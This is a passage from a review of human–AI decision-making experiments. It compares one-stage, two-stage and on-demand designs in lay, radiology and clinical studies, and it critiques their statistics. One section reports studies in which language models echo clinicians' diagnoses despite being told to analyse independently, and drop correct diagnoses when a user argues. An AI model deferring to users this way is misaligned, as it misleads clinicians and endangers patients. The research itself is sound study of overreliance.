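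This doesn't refute the argument for every task. The language-model study paid bonuses for correct answers, and Spillner and colleagues paid none. The tasks were also very different, and the language-model study had no one-stage group. The better defence of its design is that some people do attempt a problem before asking an AI. Its researchers acknowledge that answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and that many users will skip that step as language models become more common. Their results may not apply to those users.

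### Explanations that respond to a first answer

When a person's answer is recorded, the AI can also explain why its recommendation is better than that answer. A *contrastive explanation* like this compares two options instead of giving reasons for only one. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 people who chose the best exercise for fictional characters from seven options.

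One group received an ordinary explanation with the recommendation. A second group immediately saw an explanation contrasting the AI's choice with the choice a model predicted most people would make. For example, if the AI suggested pilates for a retired woman who wanted strength and flexibility, the explanation might be that resistance training builds more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. A third group answered first and then saw an explanation contrasting the AI's choice with their own.

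Participants agreed with wrong recommendations at almost the same rate whether they saw ordinary explanations (58%), immediate contrasts (58%) or contrasts after giving a first answer (59%). Buçinca and colleagues note that answering first reduced overreliance in earlier research. They suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer may be persuasive enough to weaken the benefit of thinking first.

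If they are right, the effect of a two-stage design depends on the kind of explanation that follows. But the experiment can't establish this, because it had no two-stage group with ordinary explanations. Answering first might make no difference to overreliance on this task. The two contrastive groups also differed in more than timing, since one saw the AI's answer contrasted with a typical choice and the other saw it contrasted with their own choice. Participants in the two-stage group got an ordinary explanation when they had already chosen the AI's answer.

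The two-stage group felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI (a measure that included trust) than the group that saw contrasts immediately. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, however, trust was highest among people who answered first and then saw an explanation. People may welcome highlighted features that often confirm their answer more than a paragraph on why it was wrong. The effect of task structure on trust therefore probably depends on what the explanation contains.

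### Testing what people have learned

Explanations might also teach people to do the task better on their own. Researchers can't tell this from accuracy with the AI on screen, because someone who copies a correct recommendation scores as well as someone who understands it. They need an *unaided phase*, in which participants answer new cases without the AI, after the aided one and preferably before it too.

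In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified images of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six images alone, then 12 with one of four kinds of support, then six more alone. The AI's classification was always right, but for one group its explanation described features of the wrong style.

| | Accuracy during the supported phase | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from the first unaided phase |
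|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| With correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| With incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

People who saw incorrect explanations scored 86% with the AI and 63% without it. Accuracy in the other groups with AI support also fell by at least 20 points. Measuring accuracy only in the supported phase would have greatly overstated what people in these groups could do alone.

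Spitzer and colleagues' data give only weak support for their conclusion that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task. The group with incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower afterwards than the group with correct ones (p = .085) or the group with recommendations alone (p = .356), and it improved on its earlier score. The researchers also point to the large fall in accuracy when the AI was removed, but much of that fall comes from losing an AI that was always right.

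Participants' written descriptions of the three styles provide better evidence of harm. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, against 62.4% for those who had seen only recommendations (p = .046). Incorrect explanations also made participants less accurate during the supported phase than correct ones did (p = .021), even though the recommendations were equally good.

The first unaided phase also matters because it shows how well each group did at the start. People given correct explanations scored higher afterwards than people given only recommendations, but they had also started higher, and both groups improved by almost the same amount. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that correct explanations improved people's ability to classify buildings beyond what they learned from the recommendations.

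Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment shows the opposite pattern. People who saw immediate contrasts were about as accurate with the AI as people who saw ordinary explanations (56% and 58%). In the unaided phase that followed, they scored 47% against 39%, after adjusting for earlier performance. People who saw contrasts after a first answer scored 43%, not significantly different from either group. Without the unaided phase, the researchers would have missed the main benefit of their design.

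The initial answers in a two-stage design may not replace a separate unaided phase. They show how people do without advice, and they can reveal learning from one case to the next, as they did in Green and Chen's study. But people who know that help is coming may put less effort into a first answer, so a low score could mean that they hadn't learned much or that they were waiting for the AI.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning under both structures. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient. Each nutritional fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three questions: one before the AI's help, one with it and one after it. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

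improvement = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

If a participant's score fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead. They tested each kind of help in a separate experiment, comparing it with questions where participants learned only whether their answer was correct.

| | Improvement with the AI's help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI help |
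|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Two-stage, recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only, before answering | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved participants' immediate decisions, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no AI help. The researchers repeated that experiment with new participants and found the same result. The explanations were the same kind of short factual statement throughout, so participants could have learned from them in every condition.

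Gajos and Mamykina think that people given a recommendation could accept or reject it without thinking much about the explanation, even when they had answered first, whereas people given only the explanation had to work out which meal it favoured. This account is plausible, and it suggests that having people commit to an answer is not enough to make them process the explanation that follows. However, the researchers inferred depth of thought from how much people learned, and the AI was always right. People who think hardest about an explanation might also be the most likely to remember any false statement in it.

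## Studies with clinicians and radiologists

Nearly all the participants in the studies so far were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. Clinicians follow practised routines to reach a diagnosis and have good reasons to trust their first answer, so asking them to give a first answer may have a different effect. Radiology researchers have also long tested software on the people who will use it, and they were comparing task structures well before the recent studies of AI explanations.

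### Reader studies and the washout interval

In a *reader study*, several radiologists interpret images with and without software. Many of these studies test *computer-assisted detection*, which marks possible abnormalities in an image. In *sequential reading*, radiologists interpret an image without the marks, then see them and may revise their interpretation, as in a two-stage design. In *concurrent reading*, the marks are available from the start, as in a one-stage design.

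Concurrent reading yields no unaided answers, so researchers often combine it with a *crossover* study. Each radiologist reads every case twice, once with the marks and once without, in two sessions. A *washout interval* separates the sessions and should be long enough for them to forget the images.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the makers of many of these products to show that the software improves radiologists' performance. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the agency's guidance on how to test this, gives sequential reading as an example for software that radiologists will use only as a second reader, after a full reading of their own, and a crossover study as an example for software they will use concurrently. The guidance isn't binding, but it is sensible for a study to reproduce the way people will use the product. A good result from a sequential study is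 evidence that the software helps as a check on a finished reading. It doesn't show that the software helps when the marks are visible from the start, since radiologists might then search the rest of the image less carefully.

| | Sequential reading | Crossover with washout |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use it represents | Second reader | Concurrent reader |
| Unaided answer comes from | The same sitting, just before the marks appear | A separate session, at least four weeks apart |
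| Main advantage | Little random variation between the two readings | No fresh answer to revise or defend |
| Main drawback | The unaided answer may be unusually poor, and the aided one gets extra time | More random variation, and twice the sessions |

The FDA has two concerns about sequential reading. One is that the second reading gives people extra time on the case, so some of the improvement might have happened without the software. The brain-teaser experiment with ChatGPT had the same problem, because one group got two attempts. The other concern is that radiologists who know help is coming may "undercall" in the unaided reading, leaving out doubtful findings they would normally report. This would make the software look more useful than it is.

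To counter undercalling, the agency suggests withholding the software on a random share of cases and revealing this only after the radiologist finishes the unaided reading. Radiologists then have a reason to take every unaided answer seriously, because it might be the final one. Researchers could easily do the same in two-stage studies with lay participants.

With a washout interval, researchers can collect an unaided answer without asking anyone to revise it. When radiologists see a case with the marks, they either haven't yet read it unaided or should have forgotten their unaided answer, so they have no earlier answer in mind to anchor on or defend. Chen, Liao and colleagues used a separate unaided phase with lay participants for the same reason. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, says that longer may be better, and asks anyone who proposes a different gap for supporting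 data.

A good crossover study also balances the order of the sessions. Suppose the marks raise accuracy by five percentage points and practice adds two points in the second session. Cases read first without the marks and then with them will show a gain of seven points, cases read in the opposite order will show a gain of three, and the average will be the correct five. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, which tested software for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans, balanced the order this way. Each of its 16 readers read 30 cases twice, four weeks apart, using AI for half of the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second.

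In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with marks, then without marks at least two weeks later. The study did not balance this order, which would give the three-point answer in the example above. If the radiologists remembered some marks after the shorter interval, their "unaided" readings would have been partly aided, which would shrink the measured effect further.

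A washout interval adds noise, because people's answers vary from one session to the next. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the software on 30 of 100 yes/no cases and randomly changes 10% of answers between any two readings. About three of the 30 would then look like switches to the software's answer, even if the software had been turned off. These random changes make crossover studies a poor source of switch rates, but they don't bias a comparison of average accuracy, because they affect both sessions alike.

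*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) says that the crossover design is considered the most valid, and that the sequential design is quicker and cheaper but possibly biased. Some researchers combine the two, as in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, where six radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then with one detection system, and a month later did the same with another. The paper calls the software a "concurrent reader" even though the radiologists had just read the same cases without it, so the label alone doesn't reliably show what people saw first.

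### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two structures directly with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI. Each participant examined 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, making 1,320 judgements in all. The AI showed its confidence in each finding as a percentage and flagged the finding with a red triangle if its confidence was at least 60%. It gave no reasons, so the study concerns the timing of recommendations and not of explanations.

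Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their answers for each image, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise those answers. The researchers counted a finding as truly present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously examined the image had reported it.

| | One-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
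| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

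The difference in agreement was significant by the researchers' standard (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test, with a threshold of 0.1), but the overall agreement rate is a crude measure. The AI flagged only 11% of findings and every answer on the form defaulted to "no", so a participant who changed no answers would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time, the same rate as the two-stage group. Agreement on the flagged findings is more informative, and the gap there was six points (p = 0.07).

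One-stage participants followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, so accuracy was almost the same. Anchoring on the AI's answer would produce this pattern, but Spillner and colleagues found the opposite for wrong recommendations.

The effect also seemed to depend on how urgent the finding was. For findings that needed immediate medical care, the two groups reported flagged findings about equally often (67% and 65%). For the rest, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is worth testing further but is not yet reliable.

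### Detecting influence without initial answers

To measure the AI's influence on the one-stage group, Fogliato and colleagues used the AI's 60% confidence threshold for flagging findings. A finding at 59% and one at 61% should look about equally convincing in the X-ray, but only the second has a flag. If radiologists report the second much more often, the flag is the likely reason. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

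One-stage participants reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold (55% to 59% confidence) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). Two-stage participants reported 25% and 40%. Some increase is natural, because the AI tends to be more confident when the finding is easier to see. The researchers therefore fitted a model that separates the jump at the threshold from a steady rise with the AI's confidence. The jump was 24 percentage points in the one-stage group and 11 in the two-stage group, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

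This is a clever way around the missing initial answers, and it would work in any one-stage study where the AI's output changes abruptly at a cut-off. But it measures only the effect of the flag, not of the confidence percentage, which participants saw on both sides of the threshold. It also applies only to findings where the AI's confidence was near 60%, and people may react differently to a flag at 95%.

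The two-stage group's results are a reason to doubt the exact size of the 24-point jump. Its eight members answered before any flag appeared, and afterwards they changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which is about 4% of their roughly 1,160 judgements on flagged findings. Unless those additions were concentrated just above the threshold, they can't explain the group's 11-point jump. Part of that jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the threshold, or a model that doesn't quite fit the data. Both groups judged the same images, so the 13-point difference between their jumps is better evidence of the flag's influence than the 24-point jump alone.

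The 70 revisions were about 5% of the cases in which the initial answer differed from the AI's. Spillner and colleagues' lay participants switched in about 35% of such cases. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, the low revision rate looks like an extreme form of the egocentric discounting in the advice experiments.

The AI seemed to affect radiologists more in the one-stage group than in the two-stage group, where it appeared to have hardly any effect. Without the 47 additions, the two-stage group reported roughly 61% of flagged findings on their own. They reported 65% after seeing the flags, while the one-stage group reported 71%. On this rough calculation, the estimated effect of the AI's flags is four percentage points using only the two-stage data and ten using the comparison between groups. The two-stage estimate would be badly misleading if the radiologists were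 going to use the AI concurrently at work.

All of these results come from 19 people. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they find. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, which surprised the researchers, but individual speeds varied so much that they could easily have missed a difference of a minute. Two-stage participants didn't feel that the AI saved them time, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the one-stage group.

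The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they saw one image per patient without any medical history. The FDA warns that people may read images differently in such conditions. In a real clinic, where a mistake would matter, the radiologists might be more willing to change their first answers.

### Diagnosis with a language model

A language model can produce long explanations and answer questions about them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a GPT-4-based system with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, enrolled in December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three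 next steps. Two other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google or medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the system's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one.

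| | Mean score | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | The AI-second group's initial answers |
| AI second | 82% | The same group's final answers |
| AI first | 85% | The AI-first group |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the system's analyses from the AI-first group |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is the median (89.5%) rounded up, while the results section gives the mean, 87%. The abstract compares this median with the physicians' means, which makes the AI's lead look larger than it is. The means are 87% for the AI alone and 85% and 82% for the physicians.

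The trial had no unaided control group. The 75% score comes from the first stage of the AI-second group. These physicians had a second look at each case and knew that help was coming, so both of the FDA's concerns apply to their seven-point improvement. An earlier trial with the same cases and marking scheme gives some reassurance about undercalling, because physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 74%, almost identical to the 75% here. The AI-first group's ten-point advantage is a difference between separate groups of physicians, so a second look can't explain it, but any difference in ability between the groups could contribute.

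The overall difference between AI first and AI second was three points and not significant (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8; p = 0.22). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so a moderate advantage for AI first remains possible.

The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on "clinically actionable decisions", meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps (p = 0.026). These decisions matter most to a patient, but the evidence for the difference is weaker than the p-value suggests. The score was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers compared the groups with a simple t-test on individual cases. Each physician contributed about four cases, and answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the interval should probably be wider than the reported 1.1% to 16%.

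Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their answers. In the AI-second group, scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians had to choose explicitly whether to keep or revise each answer, and they were working on whole diagnoses, while the radiologists ticked boxes for findings they judge every day. Either difference might explain why the physicians revised more, and so might the reasons the system gave. The trial can't separate these possible causes, since everyone who saw a recommendation also saw the reasoning behind it.

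### When the AI sees the initial answer

In an ordinary two-stage study, the participant's initial answer can't affect the AI's recommendation, but with a conversational system it can if the participant types it into the same conversation. Everett and colleagues anticipated this and instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

The system did not reliably produce an independent analysis. The researchers took a random sample of 29 cases from each group, matched by the patient described, and compared the system's analysis with initial answers from the AI-second physicians. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the system's output in 48% of the AI-second cases, where the model had been given them, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases, where it hadn't. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of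 AI-first cases. The sample covers only two of the six patients, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to be explained by chance.

AI-first physicians therefore saw advice based on the case alone, while AI-second physicians often saw advice that repeated their own ideas. Either the earlier timing or the more independent advice could explain why the AI-first group made better actionable decisions. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own answers repeated.

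Echoing also distorts the measures of reliance. The invented participant from earlier judged 100 yes/no cases and initially disagreed with the AI on 30. Suppose the AI now sees the participant's initial answers and adopts them in half of those 30 cases, right or wrong, and the participant responds to the remaining disagreements as before.

| | AI answers independently | AI adopts half of the conflicting answers |
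|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 70% | 85% |
| Number of switches | 12 | 6 |
| Switch rate | 40% | 40% |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 91% |
| Final accuracy (alone: 78%) | 82% | 80% |

Agreement rises by nine points although the participant switches half as often, and the benefit of the AI falls from four points to two. The AI has become too dependent on the participant, but someone reading the agreement rate might conclude the reverse. The switch rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because it covers only the disagreements that remain.

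In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the effect across 21 variants of eight language models. They gave each model 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and the case with misleading input that left out the correct diagnosis. They ran each model 20 times per case and condition. The instructions again asked for an independent analysis.

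When the model saw only the case, 65.8% of runs included at least three of the expert's diagnoses. That share rose to 93.5% after the model had seen the expert's diagnoses. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The case-only figures are a necessary baseline because a good model and a good doctor will often agree without any copying. The researchers also ran GPT-4o on answers that physicians had submitted in the earlier trial. In that test, the share with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%, which supports the finding from the small sample of 58 cases.

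When the models saw the expert's list, they included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but the list contained that diagnosis, so they could have improved just by copying. Misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without its reasoning mode but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. Two studies with the same two-stage procedure could therefore reach different conclusions about initial answers just because they used different models.

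For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's diagnoses before entering their own. Researchers can follow this advice in a two-stage trial by generating the AI's answer from the case alone, storing it, and revealing it once the participant has answered. This keeps the AI's answer independent of the participant's.

That fixes only the AI's first recommendation. Its answer may change again if participants can argue with it. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one in 97% of runs, compared with about 6% to 7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Researchers who let participants chat with the AI need to decide in advance which of its answers counts as the recommendation, or the agreement rate will mean little. No clinicians took part in these simulations, so they don't show how physicians respond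 when an AI repeats their mistakes.

### Serial and concurrent use of PULSE

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared the two structures using PULSE, a medical language model that also searches published research. The study used 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output, a procedure the researchers call serial collaboration. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in specialist training) had PULSE's output from the start.

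| | Correct main diagnosis | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: five junior specialists | 47.6–56.1% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Concurrent: three junior specialists | 45.1–59.8% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Concurrent: three residents | 48.8–62.2% | 0.39–0.75 |

PULSE alone got 57.3% right. Without it, junior specialists averaged 34.6% and residents 23.4%, so both ways of using it seem to have helped a lot.

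In these correlations, physicians who answered first ended up closer to the AI, which is the opposite of Fogliato and colleagues' result. Huang and colleagues conclude that serial use pulls people towards the AI's answer while concurrent use preserves their independent judgement, but the comparison is too weak to support this. The two groups differed in seniority as well as procedure, and the researchers don't report random assignment. Comparing only junior specialists leaves five people in one group and three in the other, and individual specialists varied widely even without AI.

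The correlation is also an odd measure of agreement. Its values closely fit the share of cases in which only the physician or only PULSE was right, so it seems to compare whether their answers were correct, not the answers themselves. If so, a case where they gave different wrong diagnoses would count towards a high correlation. A low correlation isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Individual physicians in the concurrent group were right where PULSE was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of cases, but missed a diagnosis that PULSE got right in 7.3% to 24.4%.

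The serial group's revisions are easier to interpret because the same people answered before and after. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes, even though PULSE was wrong on over 40% of the cases and could not have helped with many of them. The veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. PULSE was far more accurate than the junior specialists on these rare diseases, whereas the X-ray system was only slightly more accurate than radiologists doing familiar work. Clinicians may keep their first answer mainly when they have good reason to trust it, but testing this would require varying case difficulty within one study.

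## Studies in which participants request the advice or explanation

The clinicians saw the AI's output because the procedure showed it to them. Outside a study, people often decide for themselves whether to look, and an on-demand design gives participants the same choice. It also records when they wanted help, which the other designs can't do. But people don't ask at random, so the record is easy to misread.

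### What a request reveals

Doubt is the obvious reason to ask for help. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), people solved sliding-block puzzles and could press a button to make the AI play the next few moves. The typical pause before pressing the button was longer than about 92% of the same person's pauses between actions on that puzzle. People seem to have got stuck before they asked, although deciding how many moves to request also takes time.

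Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who requested help were less confident, and suggest that seeking help may undermine confidence. It seems at least as likely that people asked for help because they were already unsure. Only a confidence rating taken before the request could distinguish these two possibilities.

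People might also click out of curiosity about how the AI works, even when they are sure of their answer. However, Cau and Spano found that people who scored higher on a curiosity questionnaire requested the AI's help less often, perhaps because they prefer to work things out for themselves.

Requesting help also takes time, since participants have to click and then read, and some studies charge for it. Someone who doesn't ask may be sure of the answer, unwilling to make the effort, or convinced that the explanation would be useless. The procedure also affects how much help people request. In the brain-teaser experiment, people used about twice as many prompts each if they had already attempted the problem.

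### Why requested cases can look worse

A hypothetical participant judges 100 cases and can request an explanation for any of them. The participant requests one for every hard case and for none of the easy ones.

| | Cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy the study records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, never requested | 70 | 95% | – | 95% |
| Hard, always requested | 30 | 60% | 75% | 75% |

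The participant is right on 75% of the requested cases and 95% of the others, so the explanation seems to lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. In fact it raises accuracy on the hard cases by 15. The comparison adds together two separate things:

observed gap = difference in difficulty + effect of the explanation = (60 − 95) + (75 − 60) = −20

Medical researchers know this problem well, because patients who receive a treatment are often sicker than those who don't. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only makes the misleading estimate of 20 points more precise.

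The bias can also make an explanation look more helpful than it is. If careful people open explanations and careless people don't, answers will be better in the cases where an explanation was opened, even if nobody learns anything from it. The bias can affect measured reliance too, because people who ask for an explanation when they are undecided will tend to follow the AI, while people who ask because they distrust its answer will tend not to.

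### Requests in face matching

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found both patterns. In three experiments, people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew the model could be wrong but not how often.

In one experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the AI's recommendation ("match" or "mismatch") was on screen from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, which they did in 26.5% of trials. Kokje and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. For a typical participant and face pair, these translate into roughly the following accuracy:

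| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown by default | 96% | 69% |
| On demand, requested | 97% | 62% |
| On demand, not requested | 94% | 81% |

People agreed with the AI most often when they had asked for its advice, since lower accuracy on cases the AI got wrong means more agreement with it. The difference from advice shown by default was significant only when the AI was right.

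Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice more when they request it, and suggest that people request it when they are indecisive. This describes the data well, but it doesn't show that requesting advice makes it more persuasive. The default condition includes pairs on which people had a firm opinion and would have ignored the AI, while the requested trials probably include few of these. The statistical model accounts for some pairs being harder for everybody and some people being better at the task, but it can't account for one person being unsure about a particular pair.

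Each participant worked under both conditions, and each pair appeared in both across the sample, so the conditions can fairly be compared as wholes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). With advice on demand, people were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (p = 0.049) and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, though not significantly. Both changes mean less agreement with the AI, which is unsurprising since people didn't see its advice in almost three quarters of the trials. The on-demand button in the meal-photograph experiment may have worked the same way.

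In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's recommendation and could request a similarity rating, a percentage showing how alike the AI judged the two faces to be. Ratings above 60% counted as a match. People requested the rating in only 12.6% of trials, and this time they followed the AI's advice less after requesting it. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly from the condition that showed the rating by default.

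These participants already knew the AI's answer when they pressed the key, so a request probably meant that they doubted it. They made requests in 19.9% of trials where the AI was wrong and 12.0% of trials where it was right, so their doubts had some basis.

Kokje and colleagues say in their abstract that on-demand ratings reduced overreliance compared with ratings shown by default, but the evidence for this is weak. Taken as a whole, the on-demand condition did not differ significantly from the default condition, even when the AI was wrong. On wrong recommendations, people were most accurate when they had requested the rating, but that difference was not significant either and rests on only about 92 decisions. The results would also look much the same if the rating had no effect, since people who request it may already distrust the recommendation and be more likely to reject it anyway.

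### Advice shown only after a disagreement

In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's recommendation on screen, and 40 where they answered first and saw the recommendation only if it contradicted them. They knew this rule and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation, but they didn't choose when to see it.

The selection problem remains, because the advice people see is no longer a fair sample of the advice the AI produces. Kokje and colleagues report that people accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of decisions when it appeared immediately and 0.9% when it appeared only after a disagreement. The lower figure, which makes overreliance seem to have more than halved, excludes another 1.92% of decisions in which the participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so no advice appeared and the mistake remained.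 Including these gives 2.82%, higher than the 2.12% for immediate advice.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. Each condition had 3,440 decisions, and the AI was wrong on 258 of them.

| When the AI was wrong | Immediate advice | Advice after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the wrong advice | 258 | 192 |
| Saw it and ended on the AI's answer | 73 | 31 |
| Made the same mistake first and saw no advice | – | 66 |
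| Ended on the AI's wrong answer in total | 73 | 97 |
| Overreliance as a share of wrong advice seen | 28% | 16% |
| Overreliance as a share of all the AI's errors | 28% | 38% |

The last two rows lead to opposite conclusions. The 16% excludes shared mistakes, but the 28% beside it includes them because participants in the immediate condition gave no initial answers, which are needed to identify such mistakes. The comparison therefore uses a stricter definition of overreliance for the 16% than for the 28%.

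Applying either definition to both conditions removes the apparent advantage of delayed advice. If we count all wrong final answers, participants made 97 errors with delayed advice and 73 with immediate advice. The other definition counts only people whom the AI moved to a wrong answer. If participants in the immediate condition would also have made about 66 of these mistakes alone, immediate advice caused about seven errors, compared with 31 for delayed advice. The estimate of seven is very rough, and all of these errors concern the same nine face pairs, but neither comparison supports the claim that delayed advice reduced overreliance. Kokje and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, participants were significantly more accurate with immediate advice, and that shared mistakes seem to explain why.

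With delayed advice, people's final decisions rejected a correct AI answer in 4.01% of all decisions, compared with 5.58% with immediate advice. Total accuracy was 93.2% with delayed advice and about 92.3% with immediate advice, which was not a significant difference. The paper concludes overall that delaying or withholding advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Counted over all decisions, this experiment found more overreliance and less underreliance with delayed advice.

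People were also quite good at judging advice that contradicted them. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people without explanations switched almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The difference may be because the AI's mistakes about faces were easier to spot.

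### Explanations that people can open or ignore

A similarity rating does little to explain why the AI reached its answer, so people may have had good reason to ignore it. In *Navigating Transparency*, Papenkordt (2024) offered written explanations instead. The 151 non-expert participants completed ten difficult classification tasks, in which they saw an AI's recommendation and could request an explanation. One of the two groups also saw how certain the AI was. In each group, about half of the participants never requested an explanation.

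In the thesis *Teaming with AI*, which includes this study, Papenkordt (2025) reports that requests varied with people's age, education and attitude towards AI. Task difficulty and the AI's certainty also mattered, but less than expected. People who requested explanations took longer to decide, but were not consistently better at detecting the one mistake the AI was set up to make. They also relied on the AI more, about as much as people who had received explanations automatically in an earlier experiment.

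Papenkordt interprets the longer decision times as a sign of analytical thinking. They may be, but reading an explanation takes time even without much thought, and people who open explanations may be slower and more careful to begin with.

It is also unclear how much participants lost by not asking for explanations. In the earlier experiment, with 441 people, written explanations led to more correct decisions but also to more acceptance of wrong advice. The AI was wrong on only one task in ten, so following it more often would have raised scores anyway. Papenkordt randomly assigned the 151 new participants only between the two on-demand groups, so comparing them with participants who saw explanations automatically means comparing people recruited for different experiments.

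Requests were associated with more reliance in Papenkordt's study and less in Kokje and colleagues' similarity-rating experiment, although both studies kept the recommendation visible. Kokje and colleagues point out that a written explanation gives reasons, unlike a percentage. Participants may also have had different motives for asking, and neither study can separate the effect of those motives from the effect of what participants read.

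Low interest is also a problem for other designs that let users decide whether to read the information provided. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) replaced the recommendation with evidence for and against the possible answers. Participants engaged little with the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

### Choosing explanations in a conversation

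*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation makes people more willing to explore. The 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. They answered first, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could revise their answer.

One group saw only the recommendation. The others could explore five kinds of explanation, such as the features that mattered most or the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. They used a dashboard with tabs, a chatbot with preset questions, a version of that chatbot that also commented on the features participants had relied on, or a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 that accepted any question.

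| | Final accuracy | Agreement rate | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
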